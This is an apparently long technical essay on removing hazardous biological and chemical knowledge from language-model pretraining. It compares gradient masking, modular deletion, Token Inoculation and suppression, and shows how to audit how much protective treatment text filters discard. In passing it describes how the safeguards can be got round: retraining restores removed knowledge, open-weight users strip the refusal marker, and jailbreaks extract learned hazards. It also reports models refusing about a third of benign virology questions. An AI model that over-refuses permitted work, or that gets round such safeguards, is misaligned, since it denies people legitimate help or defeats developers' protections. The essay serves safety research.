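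Finer filtering doesn't help with single facts that serve both purposes, such as how quickly an agent breaks down in water. A token filter can only apply the priority set by the labelling rule.

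## Keeping the whole text and controlling how the model learns from it

A developer can keep every word of a mixed document in the corpus and control which weights learn from it, or when the model uses what it has learned. This avoids the gaps and broken sentences that token filters cause, but who holds the weights then matters more. A model trained on the whole Agent A review may retain knowledge from the production section in its weights until someone removes it.

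Selective Gradient Masking collects hazardous knowledge in a small set of weights and deletes those weights before release, so the rest can be given to outsiders. Token Inoculation leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to express it, which offers no protection once the weights leave the provider's servers. DETER is meant for open-weight models and only partly belongs here, because it removes documents from ordinary training and then uses some of them to train the model against their content.

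### Collecting hazardous knowledge in removable weights

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and hidden units, which process it further. Before training, Shilov and colleagues reserve a few heads and units in every block for the forget set. In their largest model, these are one of 32 heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units. We can call the weights in the reserved heads and units the removable weights and all the others the permanent weights.

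For each piece of text, training calculates a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to make to every weight. Selective Gradient Masking cancels some of these changes, depending on how the developer has labelled the text:

| Label | Weights the model uses to predict the text | Weights that learn from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | All | Removable only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |
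| Retain | Permanent only | Permanent only |

The model can use its general knowledge of language to predict forget text, but whatever it learns from that text is stored in the removable weights. Retain text trains it to work without those weights. After training, the developer sets the removable weights to zero, which erases the knowledge stored there.

In practice, most of the hazardous knowledge in unlabelled text also ends up in the removable weights rather than the permanent ones, even though that text goes through ordinary training. Once the labelled examples have made the removable weights good at predicting a subject, training on other text about that subject mainly changes those same weights. Researchers call this absorption.

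Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled Spanish leaked into the permanent weights, using the same English and Spanish stories on which filtering had failed when the filter missed only a few Spanish texts. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they deleted the removable weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. The leak stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when they left up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it shrank as they increased the model from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

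### The right group for a mixed document

The method's designers intend the unlabelled group for uncertain or ambiguous examples, which makes it a natural place for mixed documents. Consider the Agent A review in each group:

- As forget text, all 10,000 tokens teach only the removable weights. Deleting those weights then loses the 5,900 protective tokens, much as deleting the review would.
- As retain text, the 600 production tokens teach the permanent weights directly, because the removable weights are switched off and can't absorb anything.
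- As unlabelled text, each passage can change whichever weights already handle its subject. Ideally, the production section mostly changes the removable weights and the sections on treatment mostly change the permanent ones.

The third option could separate the review's contents without anyone labelling its passages. It also suits a developer whose two experts disagree about a document, because it doesn't require them to agree.

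However, the method only works if the model distinguishes production from treatment, which is much harder than telling Spanish from English. A developer could help by putting purely production text in the forget group and purely protective text about the same hazards in the retain group. The removable weights would then be more likely to specialise in production instead of in everything about Agent A. This proposal is based on how the method works, and the published experiments don't test it.

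### What happened to medicine in the Wikipedia experiment

The experiment on Wikipedia comes closest to testing mixed documents. Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They gave each article only the category that Wikipedia's own classifier scored highest. Biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, formed the forget group. They put a random 90% of the other articles in the unlabelled group and the rest in the retain group.

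The unlabelled articles weren't chosen for being ambiguous, but many of them must have been. An article classified as medicine often explains some biology, which its single label doesn't show.

The comparison models were the two filtered ones described earlier, one with a narrow filter for biology alone and one with a broad filter that the paper calls strict. The team calculated each method's penalty as how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, so a penalty of 40% means it would need 40% less.

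| Test subject | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history and society | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

On biology itself, the penalties were 95% and 96% for the filters and 99% for masking. The filtered models did better than the unfiltered one on general subjects because their training used the same amount of computation but included more text about those subjects. Masking slowed learning of general subjects by 6% according to the paper's main text, or 5% according to its appendix.

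The broad filter is a weak baseline for anyone who wants to keep treatment text. It discarded the medicine and chemistry articles outright, so it was bound to do badly on those subjects, which makes the result look good by comparison. The narrow filter kept those articles, and its penalty was 7%. The model trained with masking also saw every medical article, yet it learned medicine, chemistry and environment as if it had lost over a third of its training.

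According to the paper, masking makes the model forget more biology for any given loss on the neighbouring subjects. This holds throughout training, and a developer who cares most about removal may accept that loss. But the finished models differ by 31 points on the neighbouring subjects and by only three or four on biology.

Some of the 38% comes from the general slowdown, and some from losing biology that would have helped with medicine. Neither seems large enough to explain all of it. The removable weights probably also absorbed medical knowledge, which was lost when they were removed. If so, absorption has the same weakness as a classifier, because both catch protective text that resembles hazardous text. A section on treating Agent A is more similar to a section on making Agent A than most medical text is to biology text.

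Retraining attacks restored the models' knowledge of biology about as slowly as they did after the broad filter, and about seven times more slowly than after a standard unlearning method. But the models were small, and the team measured their loss instead of testing them with biology questions.

### One training run, two models

The same training run also produces the full model that exists before the deletion. A developer could keep it for vetted users, such as a laboratory that works on antidotes, and release only the reduced version. The developer would then have to guard the full weights as carefully as those of any unfiltered model.

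With the settings used above, the full model had an 85% penalty on biology even before the deletion, because so few weights could learn from the biology articles. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology text change some shared weights, the penalty fell to 30% before deletion. After deletion it was 88%, and the reduced model kept a little more biology than it had under the earlier settings.

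Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this idea into a method called GRAM. They add a small module for each hazardous subject and can switch each one on or off. They tested it on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, in models of up to 5 billion parameters. Four modules give 16 versions of one model, so a hospital could use a version with the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off.

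They also tested what happens when labels are missing by removing them from half of the training data. They trained the filtered model on the unlabelled half as ordinary text, and trained GRAM on it with every module switched on. The filtered model ended up doing as well on the forbidden subjects as an unfiltered model 85% of the way through training, compared with 60% for GRAM with its modules deleted. This supports putting doubtful documents in an unlabelled group, at a larger scale and with more realistic subjects than the Wikipedia experiment.

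But the team removed those labels at random, while a classifier's mistakes on mixed documents aren't random, because they happen when the two kinds of content look alike. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question, along with how to train such a model to follow instructions. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will.

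Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modify trained mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. They copy the experts that the router chooses more often for hazardous text than for general text, train the copies on the hazardous text, and later delete the copies. In one 35-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on hazardous-biology questions by 48.4 points and changed the general MMLU score by less than three points.

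That result is impressive for a finished model, but the labelling problem remains. Everything in the hazardous collection, including any passages on treatment, trains only the removable experts. A developer who used whole papers, as in the WMDP collections, would put protective knowledge in the part of the model to be deleted.

### Marking hazardous sentences

In Token Inoculation, Lee and colleagues add a special marker to the model's vocabulary and place it before each hazardous sentence in a document. The model learns from the whole document, including the marked sentences, and the method doesn't remove this knowledge at any stage. Later training teaches the model to answer when the marker is present and refuse when it is absent.

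The team used the keyword-based score mentioned earlier to choose which sentences to mark. They took 1,000 sentences with terms for manipulating organisms, such as gene editing and synthesis, and 1,000 with clinical terms, such as patient, diagnosis and outbreak. A language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The difference between the average for the manipulation sentences and the average for the clinical ones gives an axis from clinical to manipulation. A sentence gets the marker if it lies far enough toward the manipulation end.

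This axis suits mixed documents better than a subject classifier does, because it is meant to separate two kinds of writing about the same pathogen. But it still depends on vocabulary, so a sentence about synthesising an antidote would probably lie near the hazardous end, while a production step described in plain language might not.

The training has two stages:

1. The model continues pretraining on 5,000 papers from the WMDP biology forget set, with the markers in place, and on 10,000 general documents.
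2. The model then trains on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker in front of the answer, and on 500 of the same questions without it, each paired with a refusal. About 7,000 harmless examples help to preserve its other abilities.

In ordinary use the marker is absent, so the model refuses. When the provider's software inserts the marker at the start of an answer, accuracy on the hazardous questions returns to about 80%. If a user types the marker into a question, the model refuses slightly more often.

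The table below compares the method with two alternatives on Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. The last column is an average across biology, virology and subjects outside science.

| Model | Hazardous-biology accuracy | Accuracy on benign subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% |
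| Unlearning (RMU) | 22.9% | 72.7% |

The 17.9% accuracy is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. The score therefore reflects the model's tendency to refuse rather than the information it has learned.

Multiple-choice questions make the harm to benign use look small. The team also trained a version, in a single run, to answer in its own words, and it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions and 30.1% of the virology questions. The model with ordinary refusal training refused 48.2% of the virology questions. Token Inoculation was clearly more selective, but it would still refuse to answer nearly a third of a virology student's general-knowledge questions.

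Many of those refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers, since the original model answered 34.3% of the open-ended virology questions correctly and the inoculated model still answered 29.5% correctly.

For mixed documents, this method keeps text that filtering would remove, but it causes unnecessary refusals. The model learns from the whole treatment section of the Agent A review but may decline to repeat it. Unnecessary refusals are better for a provider than lost text, because the provider can supply the marker to a verified clinic and immediately give it access to the full knowledge. Changing the line between hazardous and benign text for everyone is harder, because the provider would have to mark the text again and retrain the model.

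Lee and colleagues also gave defensive text extra protection when they applied the method to computer security. Harmless security knowledge is so similar to hazardous security knowledge that they expected the model to refuse too often, so they added 4,173 security documents without markers and nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the training data. A developer applying the method to toxic agents would probably need similar documents and questions about antidotes and detection.

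All of this depends on the provider keeping the weights private. Lee and colleagues state this assumption and say that an open-weight release would need other defences. Someone with a copy of the weights also controls the software around the model, including the marker, and can retrain the model. Open-weight developers therefore cannot use Token Inoculation as a substitute for removing production content.

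### Training the model against removed text

DETER starts with the document filter described earlier, which removes the documents it scores as most medical until 20% of the corpus's tokens are gone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, Glarou and Jaggi then run one suppression step on text from the highest-scoring removed documents, which hold 5% of all tokens. A suppression step makes the model less likely to predict the actual next word, the opposite of an ordinary step.

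The reasoning is that a filter only withholds text. The model can still learn medicine from whatever the filter missed, and nothing in its training discourages that. Suppression discourages it throughout pretraining and requires about 2% more computation.

In their largest model, of about one billion parameters, suppression raised loss on medical questions by 4.09 compared with no filtering, while the filter alone raised it by 1.27. Loss on biology rose much less, by 0.59 with suppression and 0.44 with the filter alone. Retraining the suppressed model until it predicted medical papers as well as the unfiltered model did took about twenty times as much text as retraining the model trained with the filter alone. Every model still reached that level within the tests, using a tiny fraction of the text used in pretraining.

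These results look favourable for separating one subject from another, but the target included protective text. Glarou and Jaggi defined medicine to include symptoms, diagnoses and treatments, so suppressing a passage on treatment counted as a success. The experiment can't show whether DETER would avoid suppressing such a passage when only production content is the target.

There are good reasons to expect it wouldn't. The suppression step applies to whole documents, so the model trains against every token in them. In a sample of similar documents, about 71% of tokens were medical, so the other 29% were suppressed too. In the Agent A review, only 6% of the tokens are production content. If a one-match rule put the review in the suppressed set, the model would also train against the other 94%.

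For those 9,400 tokens, suppression is worse than deletion. A model that never reads the review can still learn about the antidote from a leaflet or a textbook. Suppressing the review's treatment section could weaken that knowledge too, because the effects of suppression spread beyond the suppressed text. When Glarou and Jaggi suppressed documents from the web, the model also got worse at predicting medical research papers and answering exam questions.

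Suppression would also degrade the model's knowledge of facts that serve both purposes. If the review states how quickly Agent A breaks down in water, suppression makes the model less likely to give the correct figure but doesn't teach it a replacement. If the model still answers a question about decontamination, it may then give a wrong figure.

Small training details can also increase the damage. An optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps running averages of past changes. In a small model, loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 when the suppression steps shared these averages with the ordinary steps, compared with 0.57 when they didn't. Loss on general text hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the damage.

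Glarou and Jaggi recognise that false positives do more harm in suppression than in filtering, and they favoured precision when choosing which documents to suppress. On labelled test documents, 94% of those above the suppression threshold were medical, compared with 45% of those the filter removed. But this precision is measured on whole documents, and a mixed document can count as a correct match even if most of its text is protective.

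The obvious remedy is to suppress only selected tokens. In the paper's smallest model, two versions that targeted only tokens labelled medical needed about 2.4 and 2.9 times as much retraining as the filter alone, compared with 3.05 times for suppressing whole documents. Relative to the damage to medicine, the first version did slightly less damage to biology than suppressing whole documents, but the second did not. The paper suggests that token selection may be useful for documents with more mixed content, and the Agent A review is such a document. A cautious developer would suppress only text that is clearly production content, leave protective passages in ordinary training, and keep doubtful passages out of the suppressed set.

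### Whether precise refusal needs hazardous knowledge

Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely the more it knows about what it must refuse. If they are right, filtering out production content may make a model worse at protective work, because the model can no longer tell a dangerous question from one about treatment.

They tested the claim by varying what the model learned behind the marker. Starting from one partly trained model, they gave different runs different shares of correct answers to the hazardous questions, from 30% to 100%. They then measured how selective the refusals were:

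selectivity = 1 − (share of virology questions refused) / (share of hazardous questions refused).

A model that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. The open-ended model described above scores 0.66, and the one with ordinary refusal training scores 0.49.

Runs that kept higher accuracy on the hazardous questions when the marker was present tended to be more selective. The rank correlation was 0.54 across 24 runs, and 0.68 across 15 runs with longer written answers. The team assigned the share of correct answers at random, so this is better evidence than a comparison of models that happened to differ.

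But the experiment compares correct teaching with false teaching. In a run with 30% correct answers, the model learned wrong answers to the other 70% of the questions, which may confuse it in ways that ignorance does not. Every run also started from a model that had read about the subject in unfiltered pretraining data, so the results can't show how a model with filtered pretraining data would behave.

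The study's comparison also suggests that hazardous knowledge alone doesn't keep a model from refusing too much. The model with ordinary refusal training started from the same original model and had the same knowledge, yet it refused far too often. It hadn't been trained to answer the questions under one condition and refuse them under another. The finding may therefore be about how to teach refusal to a model that already knows the material.

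Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing toxic text made models harder to align. But toxicity is a general tendency, and O'Brien and colleagues suspected that filtering affects such tendencies differently from precise facts. It would therefore be risky to assume that the toxicity finding applies to synthesis routes.

Rathi and Radford's medical experiments seem to contradict Lee and colleagues, since the model trained with token removal learned to refuse health questions without refusing ordinary questions much more often. But health is easy to distinguish from everything else. Their filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, and separating treatment from production of the same agent is a similarly fine distinction. Lee and colleagues could therefore still be right about mixed documents.

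Never teaching a model the material, however, guards against misuse without relying on refusals. A jailbreak can extract much less from a model that never learned how to make Agent A, and its developer can train it to refuse less often. Chen and colleagues' filter removed part of a model's hazardous knowledge without measurably lowering its other scores. If a model has learned the material, only its refusals guard against misuse. When Lee and colleagues' model answered in its own words, judges still found usable hazardous detail in 6.9% of its answers to hazardous questions, down from 45.0% for the original.

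Filtering doesn't prevent a user from pasting hazardous text into the prompt. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of Roland and colleagues' work argues that withholding knowledge still helps, because the user has to supply a large amount of text and the provider of a closed model can watch for it. The point about monitoring doesn't apply to open-weight models, because no provider is watching the prompts.

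More precise refusals are also of little use in an open-weight model, because outsiders can remove them with further training. For closed models, the choice between marking and deletion is more even, and a provider with many clinical or defensive users has good reason to prefer marking if it can protect the weights and verify those users.

A direct test would use harmless substances again. Researchers could pretrain one model on everything about a set of dyes and another on the same text without the production passages. They could then train both to refuse questions about production and count how often each refuses questions about treating stains. If the filtered model refused many more of the stain questions, filtering would have made it less useful in a way that researchers couldn't detect by counting deleted words.

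## Measuring how much protective text was removed

A developer can count the removed text before training starts, at a small fraction of the cost of training a second model for comparison, but the count can't show what a trained model has lost. Two measures are easy to confuse. The protective share is the fraction of the removed text that is protective, while the loss rate is the fraction of all the protective text in the corpus that the filter removed.

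The Agent A review shows how much the two can differ. The token filter here has the error rates assumed earlier.

| Filter | Tokens removed | Protective tokens removed | Protective share | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole review | 10,000 | 5,900 | 59% | 100% |
| Token filter | 1,010 | 295 | 29% | 5% |

Switching to the token filter halves the protective share but cuts the loss rate to a twentieth of what it was. The loss rate matters more for a model meant to help doctors or defenders, because a filter can lower its protective share by removing more irrelevant text, without preserving any more protective text.

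### Why the kept text needs a sample too

A developer who reads only removed documents can estimate the protective share but not the loss rate, because the rest of the protective text is among the documents the filter kept. Suppose a filter removes *R* documents and keeps *K*, and that protective content appears in a fraction *r* of the removed documents and a fraction *k* of the kept ones. Then

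loss rate = *rR* / (*rR* + *kK*).

The blocklist used by O'Brien and colleagues removed 34.5 million of 410 million pretraining documents and kept 375.5 million. Nobody has measured what share of the removed documents (*r*) or the kept documents (*k*) contain protective content, so the values here are made up. If *r* is 30% and *k* is 2%, the filter removed about 10.4 million documents with protective content and kept about 7.5 million, a loss rate of 58%.

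A filter that removes a twelfth of the documents can easily remove more than half of the protective text, because protective text is rare on the web as a whole. Someone who reads only the removed documents might underestimate this loss, since 70% of them contain nothing protective.

The protective share of removed documents can also make a filter look worse when it removes less protective text. Suppose a narrower filter on the same corpus removes only 4 million documents, 60% of them with protective content. The protective share has doubled, but the loss rate has fallen to 13%.

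### What a word list removed from C4

The best early study of what a filter removed concerns obscenity rather than weapons. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of web text. C4's makers had removed every document that contained any word from a list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers rebuilt the corpus without this step to see what it had removed.

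| Version of C4 | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Without the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| With the word list | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed about 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the tokens. The average removed document had about 1,400 tokens, and the average kept one about 430. Part of this gap may come from the kind of writing that uses the listed words, but we would also expect a gap because longer documents have more chances to match.

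Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, or law and politics.

They also estimated loss rates for dialects of English. Using a model trained on tweets to guess each document's dialect, they found that the list had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. But documents in African American English were so rare in the corpus that, by these figures, they made up less than 1% of what the list removed. Someone who read 100 removed documents would probably have found one at most.

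Similarly, a filter could remove nearly all the protective text on a rare hazard, and a random sample of the removed documents might contain none of it.

A developer can use the same method to study a filter for weapons knowledge, but these percentages don't apply to such a filter because it uses different words and has a different target. The study was possible only because the unfiltered text still existed, so a developer who discards removed documents as the filter runs can't do this kind of study afterwards.

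### An audit in six steps

A developer could audit a filter as follows:

1. Save everything that each stage of the filter removes, along with its source, length and score.
2. Draw random samples from both the removed and the kept documents, grouped by source and length.
3. Shuffle the samples together, so that the experts don't know which documents the filter removed.
4. Have two experts mark the protective and production passages in each document, using the written labelling criteria.
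5. Count both documents and tokens, and weight each group by its true size in the corpus.
6. Report the protective share and the loss rate for each source, with margins of error.

The first step takes little work. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on building a training corpus, reports that its blocklist of websites removed 12,057 documents and 16.8 million tokens, or 0.26% of all tokens. But its rejection statistics omit records that the program couldn't read. The saved text is a concentrated collection of hazardous material, so a developer should restrict access to it and publish only the counts.

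Grouping by source matters because filters make different mistakes on different kinds of text. Patents deserve their own group. Dodge and colleagues found that Google Patents contributed more tokens to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so many of those were probably machine-translated, and some older patents contain words misread during scanning. A classifier trained on clean scientific English may score such text inaccurately.

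The overall estimate must then weight each group by its share of the removed documents. Suppose 80% of the removed documents are academic papers and 20% are web pages, and that 60% of the papers and 10% of the web pages hold protective content. The correct protective share is 50%, whereas a simple average of the two rates would give 35%.

Counting tokens can change the result as much as counting kept documents does. In the example with a 58% loss rate, suppose the removed protective documents were about 3.3 times as long as the kept ones, which is the ratio for all removed and kept documents in C4. If protective text made up the same share of both groups, the filter would have removed 82% of it.

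When a filter removes parts of a document, the experts should mark the protective text in the original before looking at the filtered version, because a gap may make a protective sentence hard to recognise. Selective Gradient Masking deletes weights instead of text. A developer using it can count the protective text in the forget group, but this count leaves out anything the removable weights absorb from unlabelled documents.

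Developers should also count each distinct text once, however many times the model is trained on it. To make up for the removed documents, O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of the kept text twice, and Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool. Neither approach restores a removed account of an antidote, although a larger pool may contain another one.

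### How many documents to label

For a share *p* estimated from *n* random documents, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With a sample of 400 removed documents, the 30% estimate is therefore accurate to within about 4.5 percentage points. If the 2% estimate for kept documents were exact, the loss rate would be between 54% and 61%, which is precise enough for most decisions.

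The 2% is much harder to estimate precisely because a sample of 400 kept documents would contain only about eight with protective content. Finding four more or four fewer would change the estimate by half. The next table shows the effect on the loss rate, treating the 30% as exact.

| Kept documents labelled | With protective content | Plausible range for the 2% | Plausible range for the loss rate |
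|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 41% to 73% |
| 4,000 | 80 | 1.6% to 2.5% | 53% to 63% |

A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore use most of it on kept documents, even though the removed ones seem more relevant. Labelling 4,000 documents is manageable because most kept documents are unrelated to any hazard, and an expert can dismiss an unrelated document, such as a football report, in seconds.

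A broad keyword search can further reduce the number of documents experts need to label. Suppose a search for words such as "antidote" and "diagnosis" picks out 5% of the kept documents, and experts find protective content in 36% of a random sample of 400 of them. They also check a random sample of 1,000 from the remaining kept documents and find none. When *n* random documents contain no examples, the true share is probably below 3/*n*, which is 0.3% here. These results put the loss rate between about 54% and 64%, and the experts label 1,400 documents instead of 4,000.

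Skipping the 1,000 documents that the search didn't pick out would be a mistake, because they represent 357 million documents, and even 0.3% of those is more than a million.

Labelling errors also matter more when what is being counted is rare. If experts wrongly marked just 1% of non-protective documents as protective, the estimated share of kept documents that are protective would rise from 2% to about 3%, and the estimated loss rate would fall from 58% to 49%, making the filter look better than it is. A second expert should check every kept document that the first marks as protective, which would be only about 120 documents in a sample of 4,000.

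Estimates in tokens need wider margins of error than estimates in documents. The tokens in a document are all kept or removed together, so a sample of 400 documents gives at most 400 independent observations, even though it may contain 400,000 tokens. A few books can also account for most of the total. A developer can reduce their influence by sampling long documents at a higher rate and giving each a smaller weight. To estimate the margin of error, the developer can resample whole documents at random many times and measure how much the estimate varies.

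### Counting names instead of reading documents

A developer can learn little about a rare hazard from a random sample small enough to review. If only 2,000 documents in a corpus of 410 million discuss a particular antidote, a sample of 4,000 will almost certainly miss all of them. The developer can search for the antidote's name instead.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, used names to study how filters affect different groups of people. They took five samples of about 103,000 web documents each and used a program to find the people mentioned and look up their gender and origin in a database of 10.8 million people. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions. They ran seven filters on the text around these names and measured how much each filter removed.

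A list of offensive words removed 4.2% of the sentences that mentioned Western women and 2.3% of those that mentioned Western men. The three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1% for every group. By far the largest losses came from filters meant to select well-written text, one of which removed between 33% and 45%.

Ordinary quality filters may remove a lot of protective text before the safety filter runs, as happened to some threat reports that contained code. An audit that starts after quality filtering won't detect this loss, so developers should count the protective text at each stage.

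The same approach would work with a list of antidotes, diagnostic tests, decontamination products and detection tools. A program could count how many documents mention each name before and after filtering. The count covers the whole corpus, so it has no sampling error. It could reveal that a filter with a modest overall loss rate had removed nearly every document on one antidote.

A mention of a protective product, such as an antidote, is only a rough sign of protective content. The name may appear in a list of products for sale, or in a document that is mostly about production. Experts would need to read a few dozen documents for each name whose mentions drop sharply after filtering. Counting names would also miss a leaflet that explains how to rinse a contaminated person without mentioning any product.

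### The nearest published evidence

Nobody seems to have published what fraction of protective text a filter for hazardous knowledge removes. The closest evidence is in an appendix to the first version of O'Brien and colleagues' paper, which prints examples of documents their filter removed from the later training stage. The blocklist had flagged these documents, and the classifier had then rejected them at its strict threshold.

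Most of the removed documents were academic papers or general web pages. For each of the five largest sources, the team printed two removed documents chosen at random. Several are medical:

- A study of hepatitis B compared small RNA molecules in the blood cells of healthy people and patients, to understand how the virus causes liver disease.
- A Wikipedia entry on combination antibiotics explained that doctors can combine drugs to treat bacteria that resist a single one.
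- A research summary suggested that blocking a certain receptor might help patients with a lethal complication of lung transplants.

The filter also removed documents that have nothing to do with medicine, such as an article about a college basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering, and a set of translation exercises that mentioned drought monitoring. The team suspects that the classifier misclassified translations because its training text was all in English.

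O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters probably have a high false-positive rate, and the examples support this. But that rate is a poor measure of how much protective text was lost. The basketball article is a false positive, and removing it does not harm a medical model. The entry on antibiotics is about treatment, so it is protective, but it may not count as a false positive because the team lists articles on drugs and antimicrobial resistance among the likely correct removals from Wikipedia.

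Ten documents are also far too few to estimate how much of the removed text was protective. A strict reader would count only the entry on antibiotics, and one in ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The ten can't simply be pooled, because the team took two from each source regardless of how much the filter had removed from it. The team also printed no matching sample of kept documents, so even a thousand removed documents would not show what share of all protective text the filter removed.

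The team has released its training data and filtering code, so a group with access to suitable experts could probably do the full audit without training a model. That would make the audit cheaper than most other useful experiments in this field.

Lee and colleagues marked 40.5% of sentences in the WMDP forget set as hazardous. This figure, which is a share of sentences rather than papers, could also be mistaken for a measurement of protective text.

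The threshold they chose for their keyword-based score largely determines this share:

| Threshold | Sentences marked as hazardous |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% |
| 0.15 | 40.5% |
| 0.05 | 64.5% |
| −0.10 | 86% |

Lee and colleagues used 0.15 because it matched the scores of the questions in their fine-tuning data and gave the best balance of safety and usefulness on multiple-choice tests. When the model answered in its own words, 0.05 worked better. This is a sensible way to tune a training method, but it means the "hazardous" share of the same papers rises from 40.5% to 64.5% when the test format changes. No expert checked either share against the sentences.

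In the full version of the earlier Epstein–Barr example, the method marked seven of 18 sentences at the 0.15 threshold, although nothing in the text describes making or modifying a virus.

The unmarked sentences aren't necessarily protective either, since many are background. An audit might still use the score to choose which passages experts read first, as long as they also read some that it ranks low.

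### What developers disclose about their filters

Outsiders can rarely check this for commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers had not released the scripts needed to reproduce their filters. They found no strategy for filtering harmful content in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also observed that developers had become less open since C4, whose makers let others compare its filtered and unfiltered versions.

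In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman, who built the *Deep Ignorance* filter with O'Brien and colleagues, called AI companies "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. She attributed this to competition and copyright worries. The article also quotes OpenAI's description of its 2025 open-weight model, which is more specific than most. OpenAI wrote that it had reused an existing filter to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data.

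The 2026 disclosures about training data are brief. Developers publish system cards with new models to describe their training and safety tests. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI writes that it filtered the data through its processing pipeline, "including to reduce personal information". Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods in its system card, *Claude Fable 5*. That description doesn't specify whether the classifiers detect hazardous content, poor writing or spam.

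OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which follows a European Union template, gives more detail but no figure for how much text any filter removed. OpenAI reports training on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which it filtered "for quality and safety", and names academic and patent repositories among its most relevant sources. The corpus therefore probably contained many mixed documents before filtering. OpenAI also writes that it may use keyword rules and classifiers to exclude unlawful material, but a medical review with a section on production is usually legal.

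Anthropic has published more about its filtering research than about the filters on its products. Even so, Chen and colleagues reported how their experimental filter changed test scores but not how many documents or tokens it removed. They also gave no numbers for their manual review of flagged text.

Publishing a protective share and a loss rate would reveal almost nothing about how a filter works. There are good reasons to keep the hazard list and the classifier private, since either could help someone find dangerous text or get around the filter. The European template has an optional field for other information about data processing, where the two figures could go, but OpenAI entered "N/A" there.

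## Testing the filtered model on defensive work and restoring what it lacks

A model can still answer questions about a subject after a filter removes most of the protective text on it from the training corpus, because the remaining documents may teach the same facts. Suppose *m* documents state a fact and the filter removes each one independently with probability *q*. The fact disappears from the corpus with probability *q*ᵐ. At the 58% loss rate from the invented example above, a fact found in two documents has a 34% chance of disappearing, one found in five has a 7% chance, and one found in twenty will almost certainly survive.

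A real filter's decisions on documents about the same rare antidote are correlated, because those documents share the vocabulary that triggers removal. A public leaflet is more likely to survive than a specialist review, since it uses fewer technical terms, but it may not explain how to adjust the dose for a child. The model could then learn the general advice without the details.

Facts that remain in fewer documents may also be harder to recall. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, recall followed an S-shaped curve as topics became more frequent in training. On such a curve, losing 58% of the mentions barely affects facts the model knows very well or would never have learned anyway. It most affects facts the model would only just have learned without filtering, which probably include many facts about rare hazards.

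### What the *Deep Ignorance* benchmarks covered

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge carefully. They noticed that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore showed three other language models the answers without the questions and dropped the 405 questions that all three still got right, which left 868. They also used a second format, in which the model separately rates how likely each answer is to follow the question, and the highest-rated answer counts as its choice.

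The table compares the unfiltered model with two filtered ones. For both filtered models, only the blocklist was used to filter data in the main stage of pretraining. They differ in the filter used in the later stage.

| Test | Unfiltered | Blocklist alone | Blocklist, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
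| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |

The blocklist alone removed about 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice hazard questions, and all of it in the other format. It removed only about 9% on MMLU. This is good evidence that the filter reduced hazardous knowledge far more than general knowledge.

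But the LAMBADA scores are a reason for caution about interpreting small changes. One filtered model gained seven points at predicting the last word of a passage, and removing virology papers from the training data seems unlikely to have caused that. Chance or the replacement documents may explain the gain, and either could also hide a small loss on another test.

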